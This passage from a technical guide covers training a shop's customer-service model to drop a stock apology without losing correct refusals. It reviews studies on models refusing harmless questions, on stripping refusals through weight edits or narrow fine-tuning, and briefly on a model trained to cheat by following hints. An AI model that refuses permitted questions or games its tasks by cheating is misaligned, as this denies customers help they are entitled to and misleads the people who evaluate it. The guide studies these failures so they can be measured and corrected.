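The penalty alone lowers the probability of the apology by 80 points, and the probabilities of the other two openings rise in proportion to their previous values. Correct refusals fall by 18 points, although the penalty targeted only the apology. Specifying a replacement for the apology avoids most of this loss.

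Research on refusals supports the idea that openings matter this much. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) study only the first token of each reply, citing earlier work that found this token largely determines whether a model behaves safely. But a model can also apologise and then help anyway, as the shop's model often does.

### The right pair for each task

The same rejected sentence can belong to two different tasks:

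| | A request the model should decline | A harmless question |
|---|---|---|
| Customer asks | What is my neighbour's delivery address? | How do I change my delivery address? |
| Rejected | I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. | I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. |
| Chosen | Other customers' addresses are private, so I can't share them. If you have a parcel of theirs, I can arrange a collection. | You can change it in your account settings. Open Account, then Addresses, and choose Edit. |
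| What should change | The wording | The decision |

If the chosen response to the first question is mistakenly a helpful answer, the model learns to disclose addresses. If the chosen response to the second is a politer refusal, the model learns to refuse harmless questions in nicer words, and the phrase count falls just as it would after a real improvement.

Both responses in the first column are refusals. In the SORRY-Bench experiment described earlier, training the model to prefer one refusal to another lowered its overall refusal rate, so these pairs need a supervised loss term on the new refusal. The shop can also add pairs that train the model to keep refusing, where the chosen response is the new refusal and the rejected one gives a made-up address.

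### The refusal statement and the reason behind it

The new refusal in the table starts with a reason rather than an apology. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, September 2026) suggests that this order also affects how often a model refuses harmless questions. The paper divides a refusal into a statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale, which explains what is wrong with the request.

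The experiments used four base models, which had learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. Each model was trained on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. Another model had rewritten the refusals into several versions, keeping the content as similar as possible. The tests used harmful requests from AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, and pseudo-harmful prompts from XSTest and OKTest. A pseudo-harmful prompt, such as a question about how to blow up a balloon, is harmless but resembles a harmful one.

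Each cell below gives the percentage of prompts the model answered in each of the two collections, in the order just listed. The model should answer few of the harmful requests and many of the pseudo-harmful ones.

| Refusals in the training data | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful | Llama-3.1-8B, pseudo-harmful | Mistral-7B, harmful | Mistral-7B, pseudo-harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 2 / 2 | 39 / 41 | 1 / 0 | 49 / 55 |
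| Statement in the middle | 3 / 3 | 58 / 52 | 3 / 2 | 57 / 58 |
| Statement at the end | 2 / 4 | 60 / 54 | 3 / 2 | 60 / 60 |
| Statement only | 3 / 2 | 48 / 44 | 5 / 1 | 56 / 53 |
| Rationale only | 2 / 6 | 71 / 60 | 4 / 6 | 75 / 77 |
| Rationale that names the request | 4 / 5 | 80 / 72 | 6 / 8 | 83 / 85 |
| Generic rationale | 3 / 2 | 66 / 60 | 4 / 3 | 69 / 79 |

Dropping the statement raised the share of XSTest prompts that the Llama model answered from 39% to 71%. Moving it to the end instead raised the share to 60%. Rationales that named the request worked best, probably because "counterfeiting money is illegal" gives the model more information about what to refuse than "this kind of behavior is illegal" does.

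Models seem slightly less safe without the refusal statement. The Mistral model answered 6% of the MaliciousInstruct requests without it, instead of none. When Kim and Kim had a second model judge the replies, the two versions differed by at most three points, and neither was consistently safer. On four collections that include trickier phrasings of harmful requests, the rationale-only models did as well as those trained with both parts, answering 20% against 21% for Llama and 15% against 16% for Mistral. These results are fairly reassuring, though a shop might still not accept an increase of a few points if the extra answers give away people's addresses.

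Further tests on the Llama model suggest that the harm comes from repeating the same opening as well as from its meaning. Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale. The phrase has nothing to do with refusing, but the model answered only 44% of the XSTest prompts and 46% of the OKTest ones, compared with 71% and 60% without it. With 15 different refusal statements instead of one fixed statement, the model answered 55% of the prompts in both tests, which is better than with the fixed statement but worse than with none. The shop should therefore avoid giving all its refusals the same new opening, even a friendly one.

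They also tested whether a model connects the statement with particular words. In one version of the training data, the statement appeared only in responses to requests containing "shoot". The resulting model answered 72% of harmless questions containing "shoot", while models trained with the statement attached to another word answered 88–90%. The result for "money" is less clear, because the answer rate fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word but also fell to 42% when any other word was chosen. There were only 50 questions per word, so some of the smaller differences amount to three or four questions.

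These results are a problem for the shop's replay set because its 350 correct refusals all contain the stock sentence. Replaying them unchanged would keep teaching the model to connect that sentence with words like "address". It would be better to rewrite each one to start with the specific reason and end with a short statement that the model is declining, with the wording varied across examples. Leaving out that statement could confuse customers. When asked how to blow up a house, the rationale-only model warned about the danger and recommended a professional, but its answer did not state that it was declining.

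The shop's model has already had safety training, so rewriting a few hundred refusals may change it less than it would change these base models. But the pattern also holds without fine-tuning. When the example refusals were only in the prompt, the Llama model answered 81% of the XSTest prompts after seeing rationales alone and 52% after seeing both parts.

### Harmless words that trigger refusals

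The requests in the training data can also cause false refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) defines a refusal trigger as the harmless language that remains when the harmful intent is removed from a training request. One example is a request for help making a fake testimonial video with actors who pose as real customers. A model that learns to refuse the whole request may also come to associate the harmless phrases "Can you help me" and "create a video" with refusing. In the shop's case, removing the neighbour from "What is my neighbour's delivery address?" leaves the harmless question "What is my delivery address?"

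Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o turn harmful training requests into harmless ones that kept as much of the original as possible. They then trained a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused. It refused 4% of these harmless requests before training and all of them after training on refusals alone. When ordinary instructions were given four-fifths of the training weight, the model still refused 71% of the harmless requests, and 45% when the requests had been reworded to keep only their general meaning.

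They next replaced the ordinary instructions in the training data with harmless requests built from the triggers:

| Harmless training data | Refused: everyday questions | Refused: school maths | Refused: OR-Bench-Hard | Answered: harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 0% | 17% | 86% |
| About 22,000 general instructions | 57% | 96% | 99.9% | 1% |
| 248 trigger-based requests | 21% | 1% | 59% | 8% |

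OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless prompts chosen because models tend to refuse them. The trigger-based set reduced false refusals far more than a general set about 90 times its size. However, the share of harmful requests answered rose from 1% to 8%. Xue and colleagues also write that their method brings refusals below the starting level, but in their results the model refused 5% of everyday questions before training and 21% after. Refusing 96% of school maths problems is also an extreme failure, unlikely in a normal customer-service model.

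Even so, the advantage of closely matched examples is large enough to justify pairing each request that the model should refuse with a harmless one of the same form, as suggested earlier.

### The refusal preference margin

The shop also needs a way to detect a drift towards or away from refusing before the replies themselves change. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, introduced a suitable measure in October 2026, the refusal preference margin:

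m = log p(refusal) − log p(helpful answer)

Both probabilities are for complete replies to the same prompt. A positive margin means that the refusal is the more likely of the two.

If the helpful answer is the chosen response and the refusal is the rejected one, the DPO margin equals the drop in m since training began. A developer who already records the two log-ratios can therefore get the change in m by subtracting one from the other.

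The level of m can be misleading, because longer replies have lower probabilities. Suppose the model starts with the refusal only 10% of the time, and each of the refusal's other 11 tokens has a probability of 0.95. The refusal's log-probability is −2.9. A helpful answer of 60 tokens might begin with a token of probability 0.9 and continue with tokens of probability 0.8, for a total log-probability of −13.3. The margin m then favours refusing by more than 10, even though the model nearly always starts to help. It makes more sense to track how m changes for a fixed pair of replies, or to calculate it from the opening tokens only.

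Chen and colleagues use the margin to explain why training on correct refusals can cause false ones. Let ḡ be the average gradient of the loss on refusals of harmful requests. For a harmless question, let g_r be the gradient for a refusal and g_h the gradient for the helpful answer. A small training step of size η along −ḡ changes the margin on the harmless question by about

η · (g_r·ḡ − g_h·ḡ)

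If the first dot product is 5, the second is 2 and η is 0.01, the margin rises by 0.03. After 100 such steps it would rise by 3, which makes the refusal about 20 times as likely relative to the helpful answer. The harmless question wasn't part of this training, but the two refusals have so much in common that training the model to give one also trains it to give the other.

A test of how often this happens used 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless but risky-looking ones, none of which were used in training. It covered three chat models after each of five passes through the training data, with five random seeds. A few directions shared by the harmful requests' gradients accounted for 82–89% of the average gradient's squared length. For 70.3–83.7% of the harmless prompts, the push towards refusal along these directions was larger than any effect from the remaining directions, so a small enough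 step had to raise the margin.

This condition is stricter than necessary, so the true share of prompts with a rising margin could be higher. In the median case, however, the push was only 1.16 to 1.25 times the size of the remaining effect. The calculation also includes only the harmful requests, while real training usually includes helpful answers that push the margin back down. Chen and colleagues caution that the effect may not be the only cause of false refusals.

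The same algebra implies a risk in the opposite direction. Training the shop's model to answer delivery questions can lower the margin m on requests for other people's addresses. They didn't measure this, but the shop can by tracking m on both kinds of prompt during training. It should stop to investigate if m falls on requests the model should decline.

### Teaching the model to tell requests apart

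Contrastive refinement tries to weaken this link before safety training starts. Lu and colleagues noticed that as models learned to refuse toxic prompts, they also refused more prompts that only seemed toxic. Even a question about how hurricanes form had a refusal probability of about 10% for part of the training. Lu and colleagues traced the shared rise in refusals to similar gradients for the two kinds of prompt.

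The method adds a stage in which the model learns to represent toxic prompts differently from prompts that only seem toxic. At a middle layer, a contrastive loss pulls together the hidden representations of prompts of the same kind and pushes apart those of different kinds, while the later layers stay fixed. Ordinary safety training follows.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first three columns give the share of harmless prompts that the model answered. Reply quality is the share of comparisons won against the model with ordinary safety training.

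| Training | XSTest | OR-Bench | OKTest | Safe replies to toxic prompts | Reply quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 66% | 34% | 87% | 95% | 50.0% |
| The same, with seemingly toxic prompts added | 74% | 53% | 85% | 95% | 49.9% |
| Contrastive refinement first | 93% | 71% | 94% | 94% | 45.8% |

The improvement on OR-Bench is more convincing than the one on XSTest, because the contrastive stage used the same 250 XSTest prompts as the test. Reply quality dropped by about four points. On Llama-3-8B, accuracy on one set of science questions also fell from 45% to 39%. Lu and colleagues attribute this loss to the fact that nothing in the contrastive stage explicitly protects the model's knowledge.

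Contrastive refinement did less well in a later comparison by Chen and colleagues, who tested it on three chat models with five collections of harmless prompts. It beat ordinary supervised training in only 7 of the 15 combinations. Their supervised baseline already included helpful answers to risky-looking prompts, and their chat models had already had safety training, whereas Lu and colleagues started from base models. The shop's situation is closer to Chen and colleagues' test.

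Chen and colleagues propose a different method, GOAL, which combines a contrastive loss with a change to the gradients. For each harmless but risky-looking example, it removes the part of the gradient that lies along the main refusal directions. Here are the shares of OR-Bench-Hard prompts that each model answered:

| Training | Gemma-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 26% | 20% |
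| Supervised | 58% | 66% | 59% |
| GOAL | 70% | 77% | 73% |

On both Llama models, most of the gain came from supervised training on 500 examples, 100 of which paired harmless but risky-looking prompts with helpful answers. GOAL added another 11 to 14 points. Safety scores stayed high, and Llama-2-7B gave safe replies to 99% of the prompts in the larger safety test. On Gemma, however, supervised training alone made results slightly worse. The shop could reasonably start with good examples and try methods like GOAL only if false refusals remain.

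### When the effect spreads to other topics

Training a model to stop refusing on one topic can make it refuse less on others. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* first reported this in November 2025, and the final version, *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* (2026), was presented at the ACL conference. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues made two open models less likely to refuse on a single topic, then measured refusals on seven topics.

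The "safety" topic covers dangerous requests in general, and it had the widest effects. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model refused before the training, after it, and after a version that also trained on retained data (ordinary instructions and refusals from the other topics).

| Topic | Mistral: before | After | With retained data | Qwen: before | After | With retained data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
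| Safety (target) | 94.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 | 98.0 | 18.3 | 16.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 | 93.0 | 13.0 | 55.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 | 100.0 | 62.0 | 70.0 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 96.5 | 94.0 | 100.0 | 71.0 | 83.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 16.7 | 26.0 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 37.5 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 7.0 | 12.3 |

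Averaged over the six topics that the training didn't target, refusals fell from 60% to 31% for Mistral and from 67% to 35% for Qwen. Retained data raised them to 50% and 47%. Mushtaq and colleagues write that retained data can "largely, if not fully" restore the lost refusals, which seems overstated. It restored about 63% of the average loss for Mistral and 38% for Qwen, and it restored none of Qwen's lost refusals on privacy, the topic closest to the shop's concerns.

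The loss of refusals spread much less widely when cybersecurity was the target. Mistral's cybersecurity refusals fell from 67% to 6% and its safety refusals from 94% to 64%, but no other topic lost more than about six points. For Qwen, the largest loss on an untargeted topic was about ten points. In Mistral's hidden representations, cybersecurity overlapped mainly with safety, while safety overlapped with every other topic. These overlaps fit the pattern of spread, but two targeted topics are too few to show that overlap can predict it.

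A general test would not have revealed the damage. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell by only 1.1 points for Mistral and 0.2 for Qwen after the safety training, partly because the researchers used this kind of score to decide when to stop training. The loss of refusals also did not mean that Mistral had become better at recognising harmless prompts, since its cybersecurity refusals dropped by 57 points while its false refusals on XSTest fell only from 42% to 34.5%.

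"Emergent misalignment" originally referred to models giving malicious answers to unrelated questions after being trained on something narrow, such as insecure code. Mushtaq and colleagues measured refusals, so their results show that the loss of refusals can spread, but not that the models became generally malicious.

These results are closer to a worst case for a shop that trains its model on reworded refusals, but they are a fair comparison for one that relies on a one-sided loss alone. The shop should retain refusals on every topic where its model needs them, including addresses, payment details and other people's orders. It can also compare the model's first-token probabilities on these requests with the reference model's. In the Qwen safety run, the first-token KL divergence on untargeted topics rose as training continued, so this check, which takes little compute, could give an early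 warning.

### Deciding whether to accept the model

The shop needs three measures before it can accept a new model:

- Phrase rate: how often the stock sentence appears in replies to harmless questions.
- False-refusal rate: how often the model fails to answer those questions because it refuses, in any words.
- Correct-refusal rate: how often the model declines requests that it should decline, in any words.

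Counting keywords works for measuring the phrase rate, but not the rates of correct and false refusals. Xue et al. and Lu et al. both detect refusals by looking for words such as "sorry". This method would miss "Other customers' addresses are private", so a model that had learned the new wording perfectly would seem to have lost its correct refusals. It would also count an apology followed by full instructions as a false refusal.

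A person or a model must therefore judge what each reply does to measure the two refusal rates, and a model's instructions affect how well its judgments match people's. Kim and Kim tested two sets of instructions for the same judge model on harmless prompts, and measured its agreement with human ratings using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.81 when the instructions asked whether the reply actually fulfilled the request, but 0.48 when they accepted vague alternatives and partial refusals as answers.

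All numbers in the table below are invented for illustration. The shop requires a phrase rate of at most 10%, a false-refusal rate of at most 8%, and a correct-refusal rate of at least 93%, which is 97% of the original rate.

| Model | Phrase rate | False-refusal rate | Correct-refusal rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58% | 21% | 96% | |
| A: penalty alone | 2% | 3% | 74% | Reject |
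| B: pairs that only reword refusals | 3% | 19% | 96% | Reject |
| C: separate pairs for each task, with replay | 6% | 5% | 95% | Accept |

Model A has the best results on the first two measures, but it now fails to decline 26% of the requests that it should decline, up from 4%. If 470 of every 20,000 customers make such a request, the model may give out someone else's information in about 100 more cases. Model B has almost eliminated the stock sentence and kept its correct refusals, but it still refuses nearly as many harmless questions as before, with different wording. Model C is the only one the shop should release, even though it uses the stock sentence three times as often as model A.

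## Testing whether the suppression worked and what it cost

The direct test of suppression is to generate replies with the trained model and count how often the phrase appears. Training loss and preference accuracy (the share of pairs in which the model favours the chosen response) can reveal a broken run early, but they only measure how the model scores existing texts.

DPO code usually reports accuracy, counting a pair as correct if the chosen response has gained more than the rejected one, relative to the reference model. Suppose training lowers the probability of the shop's stock apology from 0.64 to 0.60 and raises that of the chosen opening from 0.10 to 0.11. If every pair looks like this, accuracy is 100%, but customers still get the apology in 60% of replies. Accuracy also doesn't detect a new habit such as "Unfortunately, I'm unable to assist", because that sentence is in neither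 response.

The test should use the same sampling settings as the live service. If the apology has a probability of 0.40 and another opening has 0.45, always choosing the most likely token never produces the apology, while sampling produces it in 40% of replies.

### The phrase rate on unseen prompts

The shop could start with one reply to each of 300 new questions on topics it kept out of training, such as gift cards. Suppose none of the replies contains the phrase. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting it to 5% gives

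p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

so the 95% upper bound is about 1%. (Dividing 3 by the number of replies gives nearly the same answer.) At a rate of 1%, the phrase would still appear 200 times in 20,000 replies, so the test doesn't show that it is gone.

If the phrase appears in 6 of the 300 replies, the estimate is 2%. The Wilson interval, which works well for small counts, is

(r + z²/2n ± z · √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

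With r = 0.02, n = 300 and z = 1.96, the 95% interval runs from 0.9% to 4.3%. The true rate could be less than half the estimate or more than double it.

These calculations assume that the replies are independent, which fails when many of them answer the same prompt. Suppose the phrase survives on only 5% of questions, but the model nearly always writes it there. The chance of missing it depends on how the shop collects its 300 replies:

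| Questions | Replies to each | Chance of never seeing the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | About 1 in 5 million |
| 30 | 10 | 21% |
| 1 | 300 | 95% |

A common correction for correlated replies divides the number of replies by 1 + (k − 1)c, where k is the number of replies per prompt and c is the correlation between replies to the same prompt. With 30 prompts, 10 replies each and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 replies are worth about 55 independent ones, so a count of zero only puts the rate below about 5%. The correlation can't be estimated from a count of zero, so using more prompts is safer. If the unwanted phrasing does occur, repeatedly resampling whole prompts with all their replies gives a confidence interval for its rate.

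Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) give a real example of this clustering in *Unlearning That Lasts*. They trained a model to answer "No idea" to certain historical questions, then asked it 400 related questions that it should still answer, each in ten wordings. It refused in 3.4% of the 4,000 replies. If those refusals had been independent, about 71% of the questions would have had none, but 88% had none, so all the refusals came from the other 12%.

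### Personas and prompt wording

The test prompts also need to reflect how people will use the model, because refusal rates can vary with the task and persona. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured false refusals in 16 open models, using 15 personas, nine prompt wordings and three labelling tasks. On average, the models refused 14.7% of requests to rate how offensive a text was, but only 1.4% of requests to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Average refusal rates ranged from 4.2% for an able-bodied persona to 14.7% for a Black persona.

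On average, the choice of model mattered most, followed by task, persona and wording, but in some models the lesser factors were decisive. Qwen1.5-32B refused 17.3% of the offensiveness requests that included a persona and none of those that didn't. Among the requests with a persona, it refused 52% of those that let it answer in any form. These made up about a third of the requests, so they must account for nearly all of its refusals. Customers' questions usually don't specify the form of the answer either.

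The results call for some caution because the study detected refusals from their opening words, and its list included "no,". It may therefore have counted an ordinary negative answer to a question beginning "Would a Muslim person classify…" as a refusal. The personas also asked how someone else would label a text, whereas the shop's customers would be describing themselves. The test is still worth running with the shop's real system prompt, a few customer descriptions and several wordings, with results reported separately for each group.

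### Paraphrases and inflected forms

A model can avoid the listed form of a banned word but still use another form of it. *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation* (Jon, Variš and colleagues, 2023) studied this in English-to-Czech translation. The researchers trained a model to avoid words listed after the source sentence. The banned words were those that appeared in the model's first translation but not in a human reference translation.

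In the second translation, 9% of the banned words still appeared in exactly the same form, and 34% appeared when the researchers compared dictionary forms. An exact search would therefore miss about three quarters of the failures. In one example, the model satisfied four of eight bans by changing a word's ending and another by spelling *diskusi* as *diskuzi*. In another example, it put a quotation mark before the banned word, which made the tokenizer split the word into tokens that no longer matched the ban.

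Jon and colleagues then trained a version with word stems in the ban list. Exact matches rose to 22% and matches in any form to 39%, so the banned words became more common. They describe this as a partial success because the gap between the two rates narrowed from 25 percentage points to 17. Translation quality also fell, from 38.5 to 36.9 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations.

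The shop's problem should be easier in some ways, because English has fewer word endings than Czech and a customer-service model, unlike a translator, often doesn't have to preserve a fixed meaning. But the model could still change "I can't help with that" to "I couldn't help with that" or "I'm not able to be of help". The shop should count matches by dictionary form as well as by exact string, then check the 300 held-out questions that the model used to refuse in other words.

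### Errors in the judge

A language model used as a judge can catch paraphrases that pattern matching misses, but suppression changes the wording the judge has to recognise. Suppose 20% of replies contain an unwanted refusal before training, nearly all in the familiar form, and the judge catches 95% of them. The measured rate is 19%. After training, the true rate is 10%, but the refusals use new wording and the judge catches only 40% of them, so the measured rate is 4%. The measured rate has therefore fallen by 79%, although the true rate has fallen by only half.

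A person should therefore label a sample of replies from the trained model, including some that the judge didn't flag. If the judge catches a share s of the real cases and wrongly flags a share a of the others, a flagged share f corresponds to a true rate of

(f − a) / (s − a)

With f = 5%, s = 80% and a = 2%, the true rate is 3.8%. Both s and a have to be measured on the trained model's replies, because measuring them on the old replies would repeat the error above.

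Quality judges can also reward a new stock phrase that replaces the suppressed one. Singh and colleagues ask their judge to score helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. These criteria are reasonable for general quality, but a warm new stock phrase could easily score well on them. A judge that checks only for the suppressed phrase can also miss a factual error, such as the one in the reworded sentence about abortion in Malta. The shop should ask the judge separately whether the reply is correct, whether it refuses and whether it uses a stock phrase, without revealing which model wrote it.

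Word-overlap scores are an unreliable alternative. Singh and colleagues show that, for the reference "The capital of France is Paris", "Of France, Paris is the capital" gets a ROUGE-L score of 0.17, while "The capital of France is Marseille" gets 0.83. Their language-model judge's verdicts closely matched people's, and using a different judge changed results by at most one point. But the judge was checking short factual answers, which is easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar sentence rewords the old refusal.

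### Legitimate and requested uses

The next test uses prompts where the phrase or a refusal is appropriate, along with the explicit requests for the phrase described earlier. The shop wanted the model to keep at least 93% of necessary refusals, but its test set is too small to measure that rate precisely. If the model refuses correctly on 95 of 100 prompts, the Wilson interval runs from 89% to 98%, so the true rate could be well below 93%. With 950 of 1,000, the interval runs from 93.5% to 96.2%.

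An average over all topics can hide a problem that affects only some of them. In the "No idea" experiment, refusals or garbled replies made up 0.5% of answers about space missions but 9.0% of answers about subjects close to the Cod Wars, one of the forgotten topics. The shop should check questions about the customer's own address separately, since these most resemble the ones it wants the model to refuse.

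Whether to use the average or the worst result depends on the harm. Singh and colleagues count a fact as forgotten only if the model fails on every rewording of a question, and this stricter test raised the measured share of remembered facts by as much as 43%. The stricter test also makes sense for other people's addresses, because someone who wants one can keep rephrasing the request. It would be misleading for the apology, because a phrase that appears in 1% of replies has a 14% chance of appearing at least once in 15 independent attempts, even though most customers would never see it.

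### General ability

Multiple-choice tests take little compute, but a model can pass them and still write badly. In *UNDIAL*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2025) used increasingly strong gradient ascent to make the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo forget memorised text. The benchmark score below is an average over six tests. MAUVE measures how closely the model's writing resembles human text, and the last two columns also describe the model's writing.

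| Weight of gradient ascent | Benchmark average | MAUVE | Repetition | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 0.718 | 3.5% | 17.2 |
| 1 | 49.9% | 0.573 | 5.3% | 15.1 |
| 3 | 48.9% | 0.119 | 16.3% | 10.5 |
| 5 | 40.4% | 0.004 | 99.0% | 3.4 |

At a weight of 3, the benchmark average had fallen by 1.4 points, while MAUVE had fallen by more than 80%. Perplexity improved throughout because repetitive text is easy to predict. The benchmarks may look more stable than they would for a larger model, since this model's scores on some of them were already near chance and had little room to fall.

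Singh and colleagues found the same weakness with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Two of their trained models each scored 57.7% on MMLU, compared with 59.6% for the original. In direct comparisons of replies, one was about as good as the original, with a win rate of 48%, but the other won only 10% of the time.

A broken model can have the best suppression score. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to stop models from cheating after they have been trained to follow a hint that points to a wrong answer. For Qwen3-4B, gradient ascent reduced cheating from 71.9% to 0.6%, the lowest rate of any method compared. But the model then answered only 0.7% of the questions with hints correctly, down from 9.7% when it was cheating. The shop should therefore check how many delivery questions the model answers correctly, as well as how many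 it answers without the apology.

### Diversity

A model can give every customer the same sentence without repeating anything within a reply, so scores for repetition within a reply don't measure diversity across replies. A simple measure of that diversity is the chance that two randomly chosen replies open the same way, which is the sum of the squared shares of the openings. If one opening accounts for 60% of replies and four others for 10% each, the result is 0.40. If five openings account for 20% each, it is 0.20.

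The shop should compare this figure with the original model's and its human staff's. It should also list the most common openings, because a lower figure doesn't mean the new openings are good. Sampling several replies to each prompt helps show whether the variety comes from the model or only from the range of questions.

### Long conversations

If each reply has a 1% chance of containing the phrase, a conversation with 20 replies has an 18% chance of containing it at least once, assuming independence. But one use may make another more likely, because models tend to copy from earlier text. The shop should run complete conversations, count the phrase at each turn, and treat each conversation as one unit when computing confidence intervals.

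Some test conversations should contain the phrase from the start, such as when the customer quotes an earlier reply. The shop can also begin the model's reply with "I'm sorry, but" and see whether the model goes back to following the instructions. He et al. use a similar idea in training with PEARL, a method that starts the model partway through a bad response and rewards it for recovering.

Damage to quality can also be easier to see in longer text. In Paech and colleagues' FTPO experiments, DPO harmed long stories more than ordinary ones. Stories differ from conversations, but this result is a good reason not to rely on single replies when checking for damage.

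### Whether the suppression lasts

Training can make a behaviour rare without removing the parts of the model that produce it. Lee, Bai and colleagues showed this for toxic language in GPT-2-medium in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Each neuron in certain layers has a key, which determines when it activates, and a value, which it adds to the model's internal representation. Some values made swear words and insults more likely.

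DPO reduced the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but barely changed the toxic neurons' value vectors. Small shifts across many earlier neurons kept the representation away from the regions that activate the toxic neurons. Multiplying the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten returned toxicity to 0.458 with no loss of fluency.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) later tested four models and found that reduced activation of toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5–24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons in those layers. This result corrects the earlier account of how DPO works but supports its finding that the weights barely change. Customers can't edit the model's weights, so the shop's concern is whether ordinary changes bring the phrase back.

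The table covers the main tests. For facts, the numbers are the share of facts the model still knew after training to forget them. For refusals, they are the share of harmful requests the model declined after researchers suppressed its refusals.

| What was suppressed | How | Later change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Gradient ascent with replay | Fine-tuning on unrelated facts | 2% | 51% |
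| Facts | KL towards a fixed refusal | Fine-tuning on unrelated facts | 1% | 40% |
| Facts | JensUn | Fine-tuning on unrelated facts | 0% | 3% |
| Facts | Several methods, averaged | 4-bit quantisation | 21% | 83% |
| Facts | JensUn, trained for longer | 8-bit or 4-bit quantisation | 1% | 0% |
| Refusals | Weight edit | Supervised fine-tuning | 6% | 61% |
| Refusals | Weight edit | Reinforcement learning | 6% | 7% |

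Singh and colleagues introduced JensUn with the "No idea" experiment. The method uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between two distributions, both to teach the refusal and to preserve other answers. When they fine-tuned the model on related questions it should still answer, 23% of the forgotten facts returned. Doubling the original training from 200 to 400 steps reduced this to 3%. The same change hardly helped the first two methods in the table, so longer training does not reliably prevent this with other methods.

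Quantisation stores weights with fewer digits to save memory. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. If two neighbouring values are 0.40 and 0.50, a weight that training moved from 0.42 to 0.44 rounds to 0.40, just as it would have before training. A careful developer aims for small changes like this, and losing them is a plausible reason for the jump from 21% to 83% in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024).

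These results for facts may carry over poorly to phrasing. Later training may rarely involve a forgotten date, but almost any later training will use the common words that make up a stock refusal. The closest evidence on how quantisation affects a behaviour is mildly encouraging. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) found that a directly trained preference for pandas kept 98–119% of its strength under four kinds of quantisation. However, one 4-bit format erased over 70% of a similar preference that another model had picked up indirectly, from data that didn't express it. Both cases also involved adding a preference, whereas the shop is removing one.

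The refusal results are more worrying for the shop. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited the weights of five models to remove an internal direction associated with refusing. They then fine-tuned the models on a general instruction dataset in which only about 0.1% of the answers were refusals, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't…". Refusals returned in every model, to rates between 45% and 86%. Training had reversed less than 1% of the edit, so the returning refusals came from a different mechanism.

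Reinforcement learning on a different dataset had almost no effect, but Glass and colleagues warn against comparing the two training methods directly because the data and settings also differed. They suppressed refusals with an edit rather than a loss, so the percentages won't transfer to unlikelihood or DPO. Still, a few stock apologies in later training data could plausibly undo the shop's suppression.

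He and colleagues tested whether the suppression lasted by retraining their models on either the original bad examples or 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. They report that supervised suppression was often shallow and easy to reverse, while PEARL's usually lasted longer. But in the cheating version of Qwen3-4B, supervised suppression withstood heavy retraining on bad examples better than PEARL's did.

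More generally, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that further fine-tuning tends to move a model back towards its behaviour before alignment training, especially if the model is large. In the experiments reported in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), models with more alignment training performed better at first but deteriorated faster when later data opposed that training. The tendency to revert could help suppress stock refusals, because models mostly learn them during alignment training, but it would make clichés from the original training text more likely to return.

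The shop should run its tests on the quantised model that customers will use. When it repeats them after further fine-tuning, it should also fine-tune a copy of the original model on the same new data and test that for comparison. If the phrase becomes more common in both models, the new data is probably the cause. If it becomes more common only in the suppressed model, the suppression is weakening.

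### From symptom to remedy

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution: a new stock phrase replaces the old one | The loss favours whichever alternative was already likely | Compare the most common openings before and after training | Vary the chosen openings and add the substitute to the rejected ones |
| Awkward avoidance: replies talk around a word they need | The penalty covers prompts that call for the word | Read replies to those prompts and check that they are accurate | Exclude those prompts from the penalty and replay correct uses |
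| Repetition within replies | The loss keeps pushing after the phrase is rare | Plot repetition and phrase rate for each checkpoint | Return to an earlier checkpoint, then use unlikelihood or restore FTPO's margin cut-off |
| Lost common words, or replies that end too late or too early | The penalty covers ordinary words or the end marker | Compare their probabilities in ordinary text with the reference model's | Penalise only the token where the phrase diverges, and adjust the end marker's penalty separately |
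| Falling probability of the chosen response | Similar responses in a pair, or rejected responses that were already unlikely | Track the chosen and rejected log-ratios separately and see which outputs gain | Add a supervised term on the chosen response and use the model's own mistakes as rejected responses |
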